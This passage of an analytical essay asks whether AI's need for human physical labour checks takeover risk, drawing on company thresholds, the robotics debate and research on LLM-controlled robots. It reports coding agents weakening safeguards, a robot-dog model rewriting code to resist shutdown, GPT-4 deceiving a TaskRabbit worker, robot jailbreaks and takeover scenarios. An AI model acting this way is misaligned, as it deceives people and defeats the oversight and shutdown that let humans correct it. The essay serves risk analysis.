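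Hong and colleagues also tested novices and left out two difficult steps, getting the materials and setting up a laboratory. Anthropic's lower threshold for these weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, so the trial is fairly direct evidence about that threshold. The higher threshold concerns a well-funded team that could use a model in place of one of a few hundred world-class specialists. Such a team would already have skilled laboratory workers, so a trial with beginners provides very little evidence about the higher threshold.

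### AI that does AI research

Research on AI happens mostly on computers, so an AI can do much of it without a body. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much its own agents do. In October 2026, they completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

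The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports two measurements at Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude counted as leading when it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

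That figure is close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which counts as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means that one year brings two years' worth of progress. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, so a year at double speed brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. But the threshold refers to AI's abilities as a whole, while METR measured well-defined tasks, which are easiest for AI to practise. OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so a company could cross the threshold without being sure it had.

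### Persuasion, sabotage and coups

An AI does not need a body to persuade people, and the people it persuades can do physical tasks for it. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google DeepMind's threshold for "harmful manipulation" covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In the largest persuasion experiment, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models changed opinions most when they packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The experiment did not test whether models could get someone to do something like rent a warehouse, which is much harder than changing that person's answer on a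 survey.

Loss of control can also begin entirely in software, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Anthropic's threshold covers an AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to pursue goals and hide what it does. Its nearest example is an AI inside an AI company that tampers with the training of its successors. In a related case, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes.

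A coup is different because someone has to physically hold government buildings. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. AI that did the work of officials, and later of soldiers, would remove this check. Ordinary software could plan the coup, and either loyal troops or automated weapons could carry it out. None of the three companies has a threshold that names this threat. Anthropic comes closest, with recommendations for the whole industry that would restrict misuse of powerful models by insiders, "up to and including the company’s CEO", but it says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

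### Would an AI run out of hands?

People who agree about all of these abilities still disagree about how much protection the physical world gives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI's lack of a body gives people almost no protection. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence on the internet would have billions of people available to do physical work. Most people already work for organisations whose full purpose they never check, take instructions by email and get their pay through a bank. An AI with money could hire through ordinary firms and divide a project so that no worker saw the whole of it. If one person refused, it could ask another. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for tool AI in 2012, later made a related case that does not need superintelligence. His *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, compares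 AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most readers would worry about such people even though they had no bodies on Earth.

There is some evidence that strangers will help AI systems. During tests in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI that posted on social media. But both systems depended on help from the people running them, and neither got anyone to do anything difficult or dangerous.

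Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered driverless cars, takes the opposing view that civilisation involves far more manual work than software people notice. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra debate when AI will be "self-sufficient", meaning that it has enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep running and growing if every person died. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years.

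Lee's argument does not depend on robots staying clumsy, since even a robot with excellent hands is of little use if it needs a new elbow motor every week. Many jobs also have to be done in a particular place. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, someone has to be at that mine. And much of what people know is not in any textbook. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. If Lee is right, an AI that wanted to survive would have good reason not to attack the people who keep it running, and they would have years to notice that something was wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the most valuable of this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

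Cotra is closer to those who think the check is real but temporary. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how it could disappear in three stages. In the first, which needs no new robots, AI directs human workers through phones or headsets with cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double output again. Multiplied together, these gains would increase physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, nanotechnology replaces the factories.

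Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, whereas the world's last doubling took six years. They also expect growth to speed up, because an industry's unit costs usually fall as it produces more. Suppose a country starts with 50,000 fully capable robots, roughly as many humanoids as the industry expects to ship in 2026. Reaching 100 million takes 11 doublings, or 11 years at one doubling a year. If the rate of growth doubles after every three doublings, it takes 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 5.5 years. Lee expects the same expansion to take 10 to 20 years from the first satisfactory prototype.

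Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar starting speed. Data on American industry imply that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts this kind of rapid industrial growth. In its worse ending, governments let superintelligent AI fill special economic zones with robot factories, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, once it no longer needs people. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, consider a case where people stay in charge but one country outgrows the rest of the world. They suggest that authoritarian states might have an advantage in building industry this fast, even if they lost the race to build the AI.

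Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and its weakest step is the assumption that production becomes fully automated. If robots do 99 percent of the labour behind a product and people have to do the rest, the same workforce can support 100 times as much output, but growth then stops until someone automates the last 1 percent. Lee expects automation to stall around there for a long time, because a specialised machine with a human helper is usually cheaper than a humanoid. A hundredfold increase would still transform the world. The country that got it first might not care about automating the last 1 percent, but an AI that meant to do without people would have to automate it.

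### What would settle the dispute

People disagree partly because they have different disasters in mind. An AI needs to be self-sufficient only if its goals require it to outlive humanity. A cyberattack doesn't require self-sufficiency, and neither does a coup, because the people behind a coup supply their own labour. An AI that didn't value its own survival could also cause a catastrophe that destroyed it. Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace humanity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could do enormous harm.

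The rest of the disagreement is largely about how many people AI depends on. Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute this. Nobody has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain from mines to data centres and track how the number changes. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could coerce, deceive or recruit that many people, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would apply even if Lee were right that robots can't do everything.

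| View | What would support it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People will supply the hands | An AI gets strangers to finish a long physical project, and nobody stops it | Small favours and gifts of money |
| Dependence on people is a lasting check | AI software keeps improving, but chip factories and mines need as many specialists as before | Few humanoids do factory work |
| The check is temporary | Robots become cheap to repair and take over more of the chain that produces AI | Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, mostly for shows and research |

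Repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and more participants would be a cheap way to test how much an AI can do through inexperienced people. Lee would track the cost of robot repairs as well as the number of robots sold.

AI systems still depend on people for physical work, and this is the best reason to doubt that an AI could take over and then survive. But this dependence protects people only if the workers can see what they are contributing to and are able to refuse. Workers who follow instructions from a headset all day might be able to do neither, and an AI could direct workers this way without any progress in robotics.

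### Language models in charge of robots

Language models already control some robots, and this creates risks that do not depend on an industrial explosion. Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania presented *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* at a robotics conference in 2025. They showed that people could word prompts to make such robots take harmful actions they refused when asked directly. The attacks worked on three systems, often on every attempt.

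Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests solves only part of this problem. A command to move an arm forward 30 centimetres is harmless as text, but in a kitchen it could hurt someone, depending on what the hand is holding and who is standing there. For *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues asked several models to judge proposed tasks for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and some accepted taking away a person's wheelchair or cane. The tasks were hypothetical, and newer models may do better, but a robot's owner would need the model to be right nearly every time.

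Misaligned behaviour can also carry over from software to robots. In a small 2026 test by Palisade Research, a language model controlling a robot dog saw a person press the robot's shutdown button. In some trials, the model changed the robot's code so that the robot could keep working. The stakes were low because the robot was patrolling a room.

Robots can also be hacked. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robots, including humanoids. An attacker could use it to take over one robot, which could then infect others within radio range. An AI that is good at hacking would not have to build its own robots if people had already left thousands of poorly secured ones switched on. The companies' frameworks treat hacking and robots separately or not at all.

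### Planning only for software

In 2016, safety researchers explained their ideas with cleaning robots and game-playing agents, and few of them prepared for a program trained on most of the internet. People who write threat models today could make the opposite mistake and overlook robots. Companies have built their thresholds and tests around chatbots and coding agents because those are the products they sell. A threat model that closely fits these products will mark some steps as "needs a person", and people may wrongly assume that those steps will always need one.

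Threat models could change faster than robot sales suggest. General models can already control robot arms, so the next one might make machines that people already own much more capable within a day of its release, unless clumsy hands limit them. But machines such as drones can be dangerous without good hands.

A company could prepare by setting a threshold for robots before any system comes near it, as OpenAI did for hacking in 2023. It could test whether a model can run an unfamiliar laboratory procedure through robot arms, or keep a group of robots working for a month without a person repairing them. Present systems would fail both tests badly, so this is a good time to start measuring.
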